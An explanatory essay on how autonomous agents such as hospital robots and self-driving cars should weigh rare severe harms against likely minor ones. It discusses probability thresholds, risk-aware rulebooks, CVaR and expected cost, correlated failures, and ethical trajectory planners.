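Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of value under risk has to accept something unattractive, so any theory that replaced thresholds would have its own unattractive implications. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies shortly afterwards.

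There are three ways to respond:

- A reckless theory accepts all the trades. For any sure gain and any probability, however tiny, it prefers that probability of some large enough gain.
- A timid theory refuses at some point. It holds that for some gain and some probability, no increase in the gain, however vast, could make up for a very slight fall in the probability.
- A non-transitive theory approves every trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first. It gives up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

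Every theory must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. If a theory isn't timid, some larger gain can always make up for a small percentage cut in probability. Enough of these cuts bring the probability as close to zero as one likes. If "better than" is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the original sure thing, so the theory is reckless.

Similarly, a negatively reckless agent would accept any given violation for certain to avoid a tiny probability of a large enough one. An agent that minimises expected cost is negatively reckless if costs have no upper limit. For example, the robot would injure a patient for certain, at a cost of 1,000, to avoid a 1 in a trillion chance of a violation that costs more than 10¹⁵.

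Deletion, tail discounting and chance constraints prevent this by being extremely timid. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million. One route has a 0.99 in a million chance of starting a fire that kills everyone in the hospital, and another has a 1.01 in a million chance of injuring one person. All three rules favour the route that risks the fire, however many people are in the building. Beckstead and Thomas call this threshold timidity and consider it untenable. Deletion and tail discounting are also still almost reckless just above the threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a probability of 1.1 in 100,000 counts in full, so a large enough harm at that probability still outweighs any harm that is certain.

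Timid theories can also make a decision depend on remote events that the agent can't influence. Suppose the limit of 1 in a million applies to the risk of any injury in the hospital tonight, and faulty wiring in another wing already poses a risk of 0.95 in a million. Taking the lounge would raise the total to 1.05 in a million, so the robot has to wait. If an electrician repairs the wiring, the robot may go, although nothing in the lounge has changed. Limiting only the injuries that the robot itself causes avoids this problem but leaves the total risk unchecked.

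The alternatives to thresholds are no better in principle, so these results don't show that a hospital should avoid thresholds. They do help to show when a threshold is worth its drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas point out that an agent that maximises expected value is already timid if there is a limit to how good or bad outcomes can be. No trip in the example can cost the robot more than 1,000, so a risk of 1 in 10 million adds at most 0.0001 to a route's expected cost. That is too little to affect the choice, so the robot doesn't need a threshold to ignore the risk. A threshold does matter for a robot that puts avoiding injuries first or guards against the worst case, because a remote risk could otherwise override everything else.

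## Giving each norm its own risk measure and tolerance

Each norm can have its own measure of risk, which doesn't have to be a probability, and its own limit below which an agent ignores the risk. A hospital could judge injuries by their worst cases and interruptions by their average, and accept a different amount of risk for each. The risk-aware rulebooks that Wongpiromsarn proposed in March 2026 let a designer do this while keeping an order of priority among the norms. They extend the rulebooks that Censi and colleagues developed for self-driving cars.

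### Comparing outcomes with an incomplete order

A rulebook is a set of norms, each with its own violation score, and a priority order that may leave some norms unranked against each other. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every norm on which A does worse, A does better on some higher-priority norm.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has an obstacle in its lane and a choice of four paths. Path a ends at the obstacle. Path b stays in the lane but passes too close to the obstacle. Paths c and d cross the lane boundary and keep enough distance, and d is longer. Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority, and keeping the path short has the lowest. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle rank between these two, with neither above the other.

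Path a comes last because only it breaks the top norm. Path c ranks above d because they differ only in length. But b is neither better nor worse than c, because b does worse on clearance, c does worse on lane keeping, and they tie on the only higher norm.

A developer who wants a definite answer can rank the two norms. The car takes b if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and c if clearance ranks higher. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change never reverse a preference the rulebook already had: ranking two unranked norms, merging equally ranked norms into a weighted sum, and adding a new norm at the bottom. A country could therefore prescribe a short rulebook and let manufacturers fill in the details. Norms of different rank can also keep their own units, such as metres for lane keeping.

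### Counting only the excess

A plain rulebook compares outcomes, but an agent has to choose a policy before it knows the outcome. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each norm a risk measure and a tolerance. The agent calculates a policy's risk for that norm and counts only the part above the tolerance:

excess = max(risk − tolerance, 0)

It then compares policies by their excesses, using the same rule as for outcomes. The risk measure can be expected cost, the worst case, VaR, CVaR or any other that satisfies monotonicity, the first of the coherence axioms.

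Suppose the hospital ranks injuries above interruptions and lateness but does not rank those two against each other. It uses CVaR at α = 0.95 for injuries, expected cost for interruptions, and the worst case for lateness. Each cell gives the risk, then the excess.

| Policy | Injuries (tolerance 1) | Interruptions (tolerance 3) | Lateness (tolerance 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward route | 20 → 19 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
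| Lounge route | 0.002 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Waiting | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 10 |

The robot rules out the ward because of its injury risk. The lounge is slightly riskier than waiting, but both are within the tolerance for injuries, so they tie and the lower norms decide. Of the two, only waiting exceeds a tolerance on those norms, so the robot chooses the lounge. If the tolerance for injuries were zero, the lounge would exceed it by 0.002 and the robot would wait, as it does under plain lexical priority.

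A tolerance also helps the agent choose when every option exceeds it, which a chance constraint does not. For the robot that has to leave a burning storeroom, the CVaR of injuries is 20 through the ward and 400 down the ramp. These exceed the tolerance of 1 by 19 and 399, so the robot goes through the ward.

### Why the ranking cannot cycle

Tolerances can make preferences circular. Suppose a designer told the robot to treat two injury risks as equal if they differ by less than 1 in 10,000, and to take the faster route in those cases. Three routes have risks of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in 10,000, and each is faster than the one before. The robot would prefer the second to the first and the third to the second. But it would also prefer the first to the third, because the first is safer by more than the tolerance.

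Excess risk avoids this by giving each policy one number per norm that doesn't depend on the alternatives. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the first two routes have no excess and the third has some, so the second route is best.

Fixed numbers alone don't rule out cycles when the order of norms is incomplete, but a proof by Censi and colleagues covers that case. Suppose A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as C, and A is worse than C on some norm. For A to be at least as good as C, the comparison rule requires A to be better than C on a higher norm. Since A is worse than C on the original norm, either A is worse than B on it or B is worse than C on it. In the first case, A must be better than B on some higher norm. If B is no worse than C on that higher norm, A is better than C on it. If B is worse than C on it, B must be better than C on a still higher norm, and so on. Because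 the number of norms is finite, this process must end at a norm on which A is better than C. The second case works the same way. A is therefore at least as good as C, whereas a cycle would need C to be strictly better than A.

### Driving past a group of pedestrians

Wongpiromsarn works through an example in which a car drives at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. With probability 0.98, they all stay there. With probability 0.001, one enters the road whatever the car does, perhaps by tripping. With probability 0.009, one crosses if the car slows down at all, because this looks like yielding. With probability 0.01, one crosses only if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s².

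The car can hold its speed, slow gently at 1 m/s², brake at 4.5 m/s² to a stop, or swerve one metre out of its lane at full speed. The collision penalty is the square of the speed at impact. The lane-keeping penalty is the deviation in metres, the traffic-flow penalty is how far the car's lowest speed falls below the speed limit, and the comfort penalty is the square of any deceleration beyond a comfortable 1 m/s².

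| Manoeuvre | Chance that a pedestrian enters the road | Collision cost if one does | Lane keeping | Traffic flow | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.001 | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down | 0.010 | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake hard | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Swerve | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down makes a collision milder but ten times as likely. It therefore looks better or worse than holding speed depending on the risk measure:

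| Manoeuvre | Expected collision cost | Worst case | VaR at level α | CVaR at level α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.225 | 225 | 0 up to α = 0.999, then 225 | 0.225/(1 − α), at most 225 |
| Slow down | 1.75 | 175 | 0 up to α = 0.99, then 175 | 1.75/(1 − α), at most 175 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swerve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected cost rises because the example assumes that slowing down draws someone into the road in 90 cases out of 10,000. It would fall only if the figure were below about 3 in 10,000.

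Avoiding collisions has the highest priority and lane keeping comes next. Traffic flow and comfort are at the bottom, unranked against each other. If these two have a tolerance of zero, the winner depends on which manoeuvres meet the collision tolerance and on how far the car may leave its lane:

| Collision risk | Lane tolerance below 1 m | Lane tolerance of 1 m or more |
|---|---|---|
| Holding speed is within the tolerance | Hold speed | Hold speed and swerve tie |
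| Holding speed exceeds it, slowing down does not | Slow down | Swerve |
| Both exceed it | Brake hard | Swerve |

With VaR at α = 0.999 and a tolerance of zero, for example, the car holds its speed because the probability of a collision is only 0.001. At any higher α, it brakes or swerves. Under expected cost, slowing down is never the best choice, because holding speed always has the lower collision risk.

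The paper's ranges agree with this table, except that those for slowing down are incomplete. Wongpiromsarn gives a collision tolerance of at least 175 and below 225 for the worst case, or for VaR with α above 0.999. This is correct only if the lane tolerance is below 1 metre, because otherwise the agent should swerve. For CVaR, the paper requires α to be above about 0.9987, where slowing down begins to have a lower CVaR than holding speed. But the collision tolerance must also be at least 175 and below the CVaR of holding speed, which is 187.5 at α = 0.9988.

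Many careful drivers would slow down gently here. Under the worst-case measure, however, this is the best option only if the designer accepts a collision at 48 km/h but not one at 54 km/h, a tolerance hardly any regulator would choose.

Swerving looks safe only because the model leaves out oncoming traffic. An accident in Romania inspired the example. A Tesla swerved into the opposite lane to avoid someone who had fallen onto the road, and the Tesla hit an oncoming car. As with the worst-case criterion, an outcome missing from the model can matter more than the choice of tolerance.

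Wongpiromsarn also proves a result meant to make such choices explainable. If an alternative has a lower excess on some norm, the chosen policy must have some chance of a lower cost than the alternative on a norm that is not lower in priority. This guarantee is weak because any probability above zero satisfies it. The paper justifies slowing down by the case in which a pedestrian enters the road anyway and the car hits them at a lower speed. That case has a probability of 0.001, whereas the probability that slowing down causes a collision that would not otherwise have happened is 0.009.

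### Searching for a policy

Planning usually means searching a vast number of policies, which is harder than choosing among four manoeuvres. The existing exact algorithms for rulebooks rely on dynamic programming, so they need expected costs that add up over the parts of a trip. CVaR and the worst case don't fit this scheme. Even expected costs are harder to handle with a tolerance, because two halves of a trip can each stay within a tolerance of 1 and still have a total cost of 1.5. One workaround is to let ordinary planners propose a few candidates and use the rulebook only to choose among them.

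In September 2026, Wongpiromsarn published an algorithm that searches a continuous range of policies and accepts any risk measure. It treats the risk calculation as a black box, such as a simulator. Its main assumption is that the risks of two policies differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them, so similar policies have similar risks.

The algorithm uses branch and bound. It starts with the highest norm, divides the policies into boxes and computes the risk at the centre of each box. Suppose L is 10, the risk at the centre is 5, and no policy in the box is more than 0.1 away from the centre. Every policy in the box then has a risk between 4 and 6. If the tolerance is 3, every policy in the box has an excess of at least 1, so the algorithm can discard the box if it has already found a policy elsewhere with an excess of 0.5. It then splits the widest remaining box in two,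 which tightens the bounds, and repeats.

Once the algorithm finds a policy within the tolerance, it stops looking for the lowest risk. It only identifies which policies meet the tolerance, then moves on to the next norm with those policies. It can stop at any time and return the best policy found so far, with a certified limit for each norm on how much lower the excess could be among the policies that remained after the higher-priority norms. Under further assumptions, these limits shrink to zero as computing time increases.

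On a two-variable test problem with a known solution, the new algorithm certified a gap as small as that of a standard branch-and-bound method that also used the tolerance, and it narrowed down the remaining policies substantially faster. However, it requires a complete order, so the designer must first rank or merge any norms that the rulebook left unranked.

### Merging on a motorway

The more realistic test is a simulated lane change. A car at 15 m/s has five seconds to merge between two vehicles about 80 metres apart that travel at roughly the same speed. Their drivers may react promptly, late, weakly or not at all. The driver behind ignores the car with probability 0.1, and the driver ahead does so with probability 0.3. Eight numbers describe the car's path, and the simulator tests each path on the same 200 samples of driver behaviour.

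The search starts from a smooth path that takes no account of the other vehicles. The norms are listed from highest to lowest priority:

| Norm | Violation cost | Risk measure | Tolerance | Excess at the start | Excess at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | Depth of overlap between vehicles | CVaR, worst 5% | 0.015 m | 0 | 0 |
| Do not make the rear vehicle brake | Its hardest braking | CVaR, worst 10% | 2.75 m/s² | 0.28 | 0 |
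| Keep a 3-second headway | Largest shortfall | CVaR, worst 10% | 2 s | 0 | 0 |
| Comfort | Acceleration and curvature beyond comfortable limits | None, as the cost is certain | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The algorithm eliminated the excess braking in 0.66 milliseconds and reached its final path within 22 milliseconds. Its time limit was 50 milliseconds, which would allow a car to replan 20 times a second, but that limit excludes the time spent computing risks. The search needed about 370 risk values, which could take up to 74,000 simulated merges, so the test does not show that a car could plan this way in real time. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces the simulator in practice, in which case the bounds would also have to allow for the network's errors.

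The certificates are less certain than their name suggests, because the proofs require a known L and this test uses an estimate. The estimate is the steepest change in risk between sampled pairs of paths, multiplied by a safety factor. The bounds also apply only to the 200 samples, and the worst 5% of these is just ten cases.

The boxes must also have stayed large. Halving every side of an eight-dimensional box takes 255 splits if the algorithm discards nothing, but 370 risk values are enough for fewer than 200 splits. The lower bound on discomfort was therefore probably loose. The test is good evidence that the algorithm quickly finds an acceptable path, but weaker evidence that it can prove the path is close to the best.

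### No credit below the tolerance

In the merging test, the algorithm found paths that made the driver behind brake less than the first acceptable path did. It did not prefer these paths, because all of them, including the first, were within the tolerance. This is intentional and leaves the choice to the lower norms.

The same feature can have an alarming result in the hospital. Suppose the tolerance is 20 for injuries and zero for interruptions. The ward then exceeds no tolerance, while the lounge exceeds the tolerance for interruptions by 2. The robot goes through the ward to avoid disturbing a conversation, even though an injury is 10,000 times more likely there.

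A designer can list the injury norm twice, once at the top with a tolerance and once at the bottom without one, so that the remaining injury risk breaks ties. Adding a norm at the bottom never reverses an existing preference, so it can't keep this robot out of the ward when the interruption norm already determines the choice. To do that, the designer would have to put the remaining injury risk on the same level as interruptions and weigh one against the other, which requires the exchange rate that the rulebook was meant to avoid.

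### A jump at the tolerance

As with a probability threshold, a tiny change in a tolerance can change what the agent does. When holding speed and slowing down both exceed the collision tolerance in the pedestrian example, a car allowed to leave its lane by a metre swerves, while one allowed to leave it by 99 centimetres brakes to a stop. The rulebook thus avoids the circular choices in Stefánsson's trilemma but allows tiny differences to have extreme effects.

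Small differences in violation also cause trouble when there is no uncertainty. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) proposes a pass-or-fail test for a car's driving. A controller looks for a better way to drive the same scenario, first trying to satisfy every norm and then relaxing them, starting with those of lowest priority. The car fails if the controller finds an alternative with even a slightly smaller violation. Xiao and colleagues concede that this may fail too many cars, and suggest adding a "provisional pass" that leads to further investigation.

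A middle band around each tolerance could work the same way. The hospital robot might call a nurse when a route's injury risk falls within the band, instead of deciding alone. The band would also have sharp edges, but crossing one would only change whether the robot calls a nurse.

### Who sets the tolerances

Any of the four manoeuvres in the pedestrian example can rank first under the same order of priority, so whoever chooses the risk measures and tolerances largely decides what the car does. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a designer could add these choices to a regulator's rulebook, which would leave the designer a great deal of power. In the merging test, the norm calls for a headway of three seconds, but a tolerance of two seconds allows the smallest headway to average only one second in the worst tenth of cases. The collision tolerance of 1.5 centimetres is an average over ten cases,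 so it would allow one merge in 200 to end in a crash with the vehicles overlapping by 15 centimetres.

Censi and colleagues hold that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability, after an informed public debate. In one of their experiments, a car travelling at 9.5 m/s suddenly detects two vehicles 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, and cannot stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because this gives it more distance to brake. If avoiding collisions that are its own fault takes priority, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there, which is driving against the traffic.

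The same argument applies to tolerances, but a public debate could hardly cover them all. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 norms, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Each norm would need a risk measure and a tolerance. The total risk allowed also depends on how a designer divides up the norms. If the hospital replaced its injury norm with separate norms for patients, visitors and staff, each with the old tolerance, the robot could impose up to three times as much risk.

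Wongpiromsarn mentions learning tolerances from expert demonstrations or from safety records. Demonstrations may not be enough to set them, because people disagree about the best way to drive.

Someone could also approve individual violations. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a backup planner that takes over when the usual one cannot find a path that satisfies every norm. Because the backup planner's paths break norms on purpose, the paper recommends that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve them. A nurse might have time to do this for a hospital robot, but no person could do it for a car that replans 20 times a second. An automated check would need its own tolerances.

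## Rare severe violations against likely minor ones

On the ward route, the hospital robot risks a rare but severe violation, and on the lounge route it risks a minor but likely one. The criteria disagree about which risk is worse, and some of them reject both routes:

| Criterion | Ward route | Lounge route | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected violation cost | 1 | 2.0001 | 10 | Ward |
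| VaR, α = 0.95 | 0 | 4 | 10 | Ward |
| CVaR, α = 0.95 | 20 | 4.002 | 10 | Lounge |
| Highest expected cost over plausible models | 3.996 | 2.401 | 10 | Lounge |
| Injury risk first, ignoring risks below 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | Lounge, on the lower norms |
| Injury risk (CVaR) above a tolerance of 1, then the lower norms | 19 | 0 | 0 | Lounge, on the lower norms |
| Injury risk first, with no threshold | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 0 | Waiting |
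| Worst-case violation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | Waiting |

Expected cost and VaR both favour the ward. The injury adds little to expected cost once weighted by its probability, and VaR at this level excludes it.

### Two sources of caution

A designer who wants a more cautious robot can raise α or the cost of an injury. Suppose the cost stays at 1,000 and the robot minimises CVaR. The ward's CVaR is 1/(1 − α) until it reaches its maximum of 1,000 at α = 0.999. Once α is above 0.5, every lounge trip in the tail involves at least an interruption, so the lounge's CVaR is about 4 + 0.0001/(1 − α). As α rises, the robot takes the ward until the two CVaRs are equal at about 0.75, then takes the lounge until its CVaR reaches 10, the cost of waiting, at about 0.99998, and waits after that.

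If the robot minimises expected cost instead, raising the cost of an injury has the same effect. The robot switches to the lounge when that cost reaches about 2,000 and to waiting when it reaches 80 million.

Since both settings produce the same choices in the same order, an observer who sees the robot in the lounge can't tell why it is there. Either setting can also offset the other. If an injury had a cost of only 100, the robot would leave the ward only if α were above 0.975, while at a cost of 3,000 it would avoid the ward even at α = 0.

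CVaR magnifies rarer violations more, up to a limit, while a higher weight on an injury magnifies it by the same factor whatever its probability. An inspector can use this difference to find out which setting makes a robot cautious.

One test is to have the robot choose between one certain injury and a number of certain interruptions. It should accept up to 1,250 interruptions to prevent the injury if the injury cost is 5,000, but only 250 if the cost is 1,000. Raising α doesn't change either limit, because the outcomes are certain.

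Another test is to offer a choice between two large risks. At α = 0.95, injury risks of 10% and 20% both have a CVaR of 1,000, because in each case the worst 5% of outcomes are all injuries. A robot that considers only CVaR would therefore not accept even a slight delay to reduce the risk from 20% to 10%, whereas one that minimises expected cost would accept a delay with a cost of up to 100. This is also a reason to break ties in CVaR by expected cost.

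### One trip or ten thousand

The lounge has the lower CVaR for a single trip, but the ward does for a year's 100,000 trips. The next table shows where the ranking changes. It gives the CVaR of the total cost at α = 0.95, divided by the number of trips, assuming independent trips.

| Number of trips | Ward route | Lounge route | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.00 | 10 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 2.41 | 10 |
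| 1,000 | 3.5 | 2.13 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.71 | 2.04 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1.21 | 2.01 | 10 |

Over 10,000 trips through the ward, the number of injuries averages 10 and almost exactly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare independent events. The worst 5% of cases average 17.1 injuries, so the CVaR is about 17,100. In the lounge, the average is 5,000 interruptions with a standard deviation of 50. The worst 5% of a bell curve lies on average 2.06 standard deviations above its mean, which gives about 5,103 interruptions. Including the small risk of an injury, the lounge's CVaR is about 20,400. The ward is now the better route, and the ranking changes at around 4,700 trips.

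On a single trip, all the injuries fall within the worst 5% of outcomes, so CVaR gives them 20 times the weight they have in expected cost. Over 10,000 trips, there is almost always at least one injury, and even the worst 5% of cases have only 1.7 times the average number. As the number of trips grows, this ratio approaches 1 and CVaR approaches expected cost. If the robot instead minimises expected cost, with the cost of an injury raised to 5,000, it prefers the lounge to the ward for any number of trips.

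Thoma (2022) argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that whether to assess a machine's choices one at a time or together depends on whom it acts for. If it stands in for an individual user, its designer should consider each choice on its own, as the user would. People are often risk-averse in such choices, which seems neither irrational nor immoral. If the machine stands in for a designer or regulator, its choices are part of a large set, and it should be risk-neutral in each because this almost certainly gives better results overall.

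Thoma considers two arguments for the individual's perspective. It seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices that they didn't design and that make sense only in the aggregate. Letting individuals decide also avoids imposing one answer where reasonable people disagree. But people may then choose settings that leave everyone worse off. For example, each car owner might pick a selfish setting even though all of them would prefer that everyone picked an altruistic one. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* also points out that people's attitudes to risk vary widely, so the individual's perspective doesn't give a single level of caution.

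In the hospital, the patients bear the risk of injury, so the relevant trips for each patient are those that pass their bed. There will usually be far fewer than 4,700 of these, which favours judging the ward by single trips or short series even though the fleet makes thousands.

### When identical robots fail together

The case for risk neutrality in the aggregate also assumes that failures are largely independent. If the ward's entire injury risk comes from a shared software flaw that causes an injury on every trip, the CVaR of 10,000 trips is 200,000 instead of 17,100. That is 20 per trip, the same as for a single trip, so adding trips no longer reduces the risk per trip. If interruptions in the lounge remain independent, its CVaR is still about 20,400, and the robots should go there.

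Even a small shared risk can change which route has the higher CVaR. If 2% of the ward's injury risk comes from such a flaw, which means a probability of 1 in 50,000, the CVaR of 10,000 trips through the ward is about 20,800, already more than the lounge's. A hospital would need a very large amount of testing to rule out a flaw this unlikely, so it can't safely assume that its robots fail independently.

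The calculation assumes that nobody intervenes. If the trips happen one after another and the hospital stops the fleet after three injuries in a row, the flaw injures three people instead of 10,000. Three consecutive injuries would almost never happen by chance, so this rule would cause few false alarms. The rule doesn't help if all the robots set off at once with the same new software, which is a good reason to update a few robots at a time.

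### Ten injuries or 5,000 interruptions

Over 10,000 trips, a robot that minimises expected cost will injure about ten patients to avoid about 5,000 interruptions. Many people would object to this and might blame the criterion for neglecting rare disasters.

Someone could also accept the exchange when the numbers are certain but refuse to send the robot through the ward on any particular trip. That person agrees with the weights but is averse to risk, so CVaR is suitable for representing their view.

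A more radical objection is that no number of interruptions could justify an injury, because no single person suffers more than an interruption. Lexical priority can express this, but it risks paralysis. The objection concerns how harm is distributed between people. None of the criteria in the opening table accounts for this, so they would produce the same result if all ten injuries happened to one patient.

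### Distributing risk between people

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner for self-driving cars that accounts for who bears the risk. At every time step, the planner generates many possible paths for the car and estimates each road user's risk on each path. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1.

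The harm estimate starts with how abruptly a collision would change a person's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, with masses m, speeds v and an angle θ between their directions, the change is:

Δv of A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos θ)

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 m/s hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by 14.3 m/s and the car's by only 0.7 m/s. A statistical model based on American crash records converts the change in speed and the area of impact into a probability of serious injury. It treats vehicle occupants separately from pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out personal characteristics such as age and gender.

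The planner sets a maximum acceptable risk and allows a path above it only if there is no alternative. In that case it considers nothing but risk. Otherwise it also considers comfort and progress towards the destination. Four further principles determine the cost of a path's risk:

- The Bayes principle minimises the average risk of all road users.
- The equality principle minimises the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
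- The maximin principle minimises the greatest possible harm, regardless of its probability.
- The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk of people who helped to create it, for example by breaking traffic rules, but never ignores that risk completely.

The Bayes principle corresponds to expected cost, and the maximin principle to the worst case. Because maximin is only one term in a weighted sum, a remote possibility of severe harm can't determine the decision by itself, as it can under a pure worst-case rule.

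The equality principle addresses the concentration of risk. Suppose one path exposes one of three people to a 3% risk and the other two to none, while a second path exposes each of them to a 1% risk. The average risk is 1% on both paths, but the average difference in risk between pairs of people is 2 percentage points on the first and zero on the second, so the planner ranks the second path higher.

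However, the equality principle can also favour endangering more people. Suppose there are only two road users, and a collision would be equally harmful to either. If one has a risk of 3% and the other has none, the Bayes term is 1.5% and the equality term is 3%, which add up to 4.5% with equal weights. If both have a risk of 3%, the Bayes term is 3% and the equality term is zero, which add up to 3%. The second total is lower, so the planner would endanger both people rather than one, although this makes nobody safer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A designer can avoid the problem, for any number of road users, by giving equality less than half the weight of the Bayes principle. Geisslinger and colleagues weighted all principles equally in their tests, but only as an example, and they want a social consensus to determine the actual weights.

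They compared the ethical planner with a "selfish" one that minimises only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignores risk. Each drove through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others written to create dangerous situations. They then examined the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical one put others at much lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the car's occupants because a collision would harm them more.

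The accidents that actually happened in the simulation give weaker support, because the total harm to people outside the car was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The simulated traffic also didn't react to the car, and the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the evaluation. TUM (2023), their university in Munich, announced plans to test the software on real roads with its research vehicle EDGAR.

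### Risk from other drivers' perspectives

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the planner measures other people's risk correctly, arguing that it assesses risk only from the car's perspective. For example, a self-driving car may determine that it can safely cut in front of a slower vehicle, but the other driver can't predict what it will do because it has been in their blind spot.

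They also claim that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party, but that seems mistaken, because the harm formula gives the pedestrian and the car very different values. Their point about what other drivers can predict is stronger, since Geisslinger and colleagues model only the car's uncertainty about others.

Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner with three settings. The egoistic setting minimises the car's risk, the altruistic one minimises everyone else's, and the collective one minimises the average of the two. They ran each of 683 scenarios once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the others, setting other drivers' uncertainty about the car's movements to low, moderate and then high.

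Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk per other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting gave the worst overall result. It put the car at much greater risk without consistently protecting others much better than the collective setting did. At a T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while in the other two settings it stopped and let the vehicle pass. When other drivers could predict the car's movements well, the car drove more assertively in the collective setting and merged into a narrow gap that it otherwise avoided.

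These results suggest that a car can often reduce other people's risk while making its own passengers only slightly worse off. But the study measured risk with the same model the planner used to minimise it, and the other vehicles again did not react. The researchers also had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models for estimating it are still at an early stage. The study compares different settings of one planner, so it isn't a direct test of Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. The collective setting adds up everyone's risk without an equality term, so it would allow a high risk to one person if that reduced the total enough.

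### How people judge the trade-off

Surveys can show what trade-offs people want machines to make, but the available studies cover only part of the question. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other vehicles in a picture. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. It was least likely when the car drove exactly in the middle.

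On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. With five passengers on one side and one on the other, the fitted average position was 61 on a scale where the middle was about 50. For participants who imagined riding in the self-driving car themselves, it was 58, which was not a significant difference. Participants therefore accepted a higher risk to themselves to make a collision with the fuller car less likely. Confusion probably doesn't explain this, because 99 of 108 people in a follow-up survey knew the middle was safest.

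The result shows that people care about more than the probability of a collision, but it doesn't show that they are risk-averse. Someone who wanted only to minimise expected deaths would also keep further away from the fuller car. Since all collisions were fatal, the survey can't show how people weigh an injury against a minor nuisance.

*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) varied the risk of injury in four experiments. Most participants programmed their car to save five pedestrians instead of the driver, but the perceived risk of injury affected this choice. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) tested how people react when a self-driving car explains its actions incorrectly. The potential harm in a driving situation influenced their judgements of the car whether or not its explanation was correct.

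None of these experiments has people choose between a machine that rarely causes serious harm and one that often causes minor harm. *AI Mismatches* (2025) suggests that either kind of error might be acceptable in an AI product. In its case studies, many failures occurred because developers had underestimated how severe and frequent errors would be. A hospital's estimates could be wrong in the same way, which would distort both the weights and the probabilities.

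A hospital could ask its patients and staff the missing question in three versions: ten certain injuries against 5,000 certain interruptions, a single trip through the ward or the lounge, and a series of 10,000 trips. Answers to the first version, where the outcomes are certain, would show how people weigh injuries against interruptions. If they preferred the ten injuries in that version but chose the lounge for a single trip, that would be evidence of risk aversion. Their answers for the series would show whether the risk aversion persists when the risks are spread over many trips.
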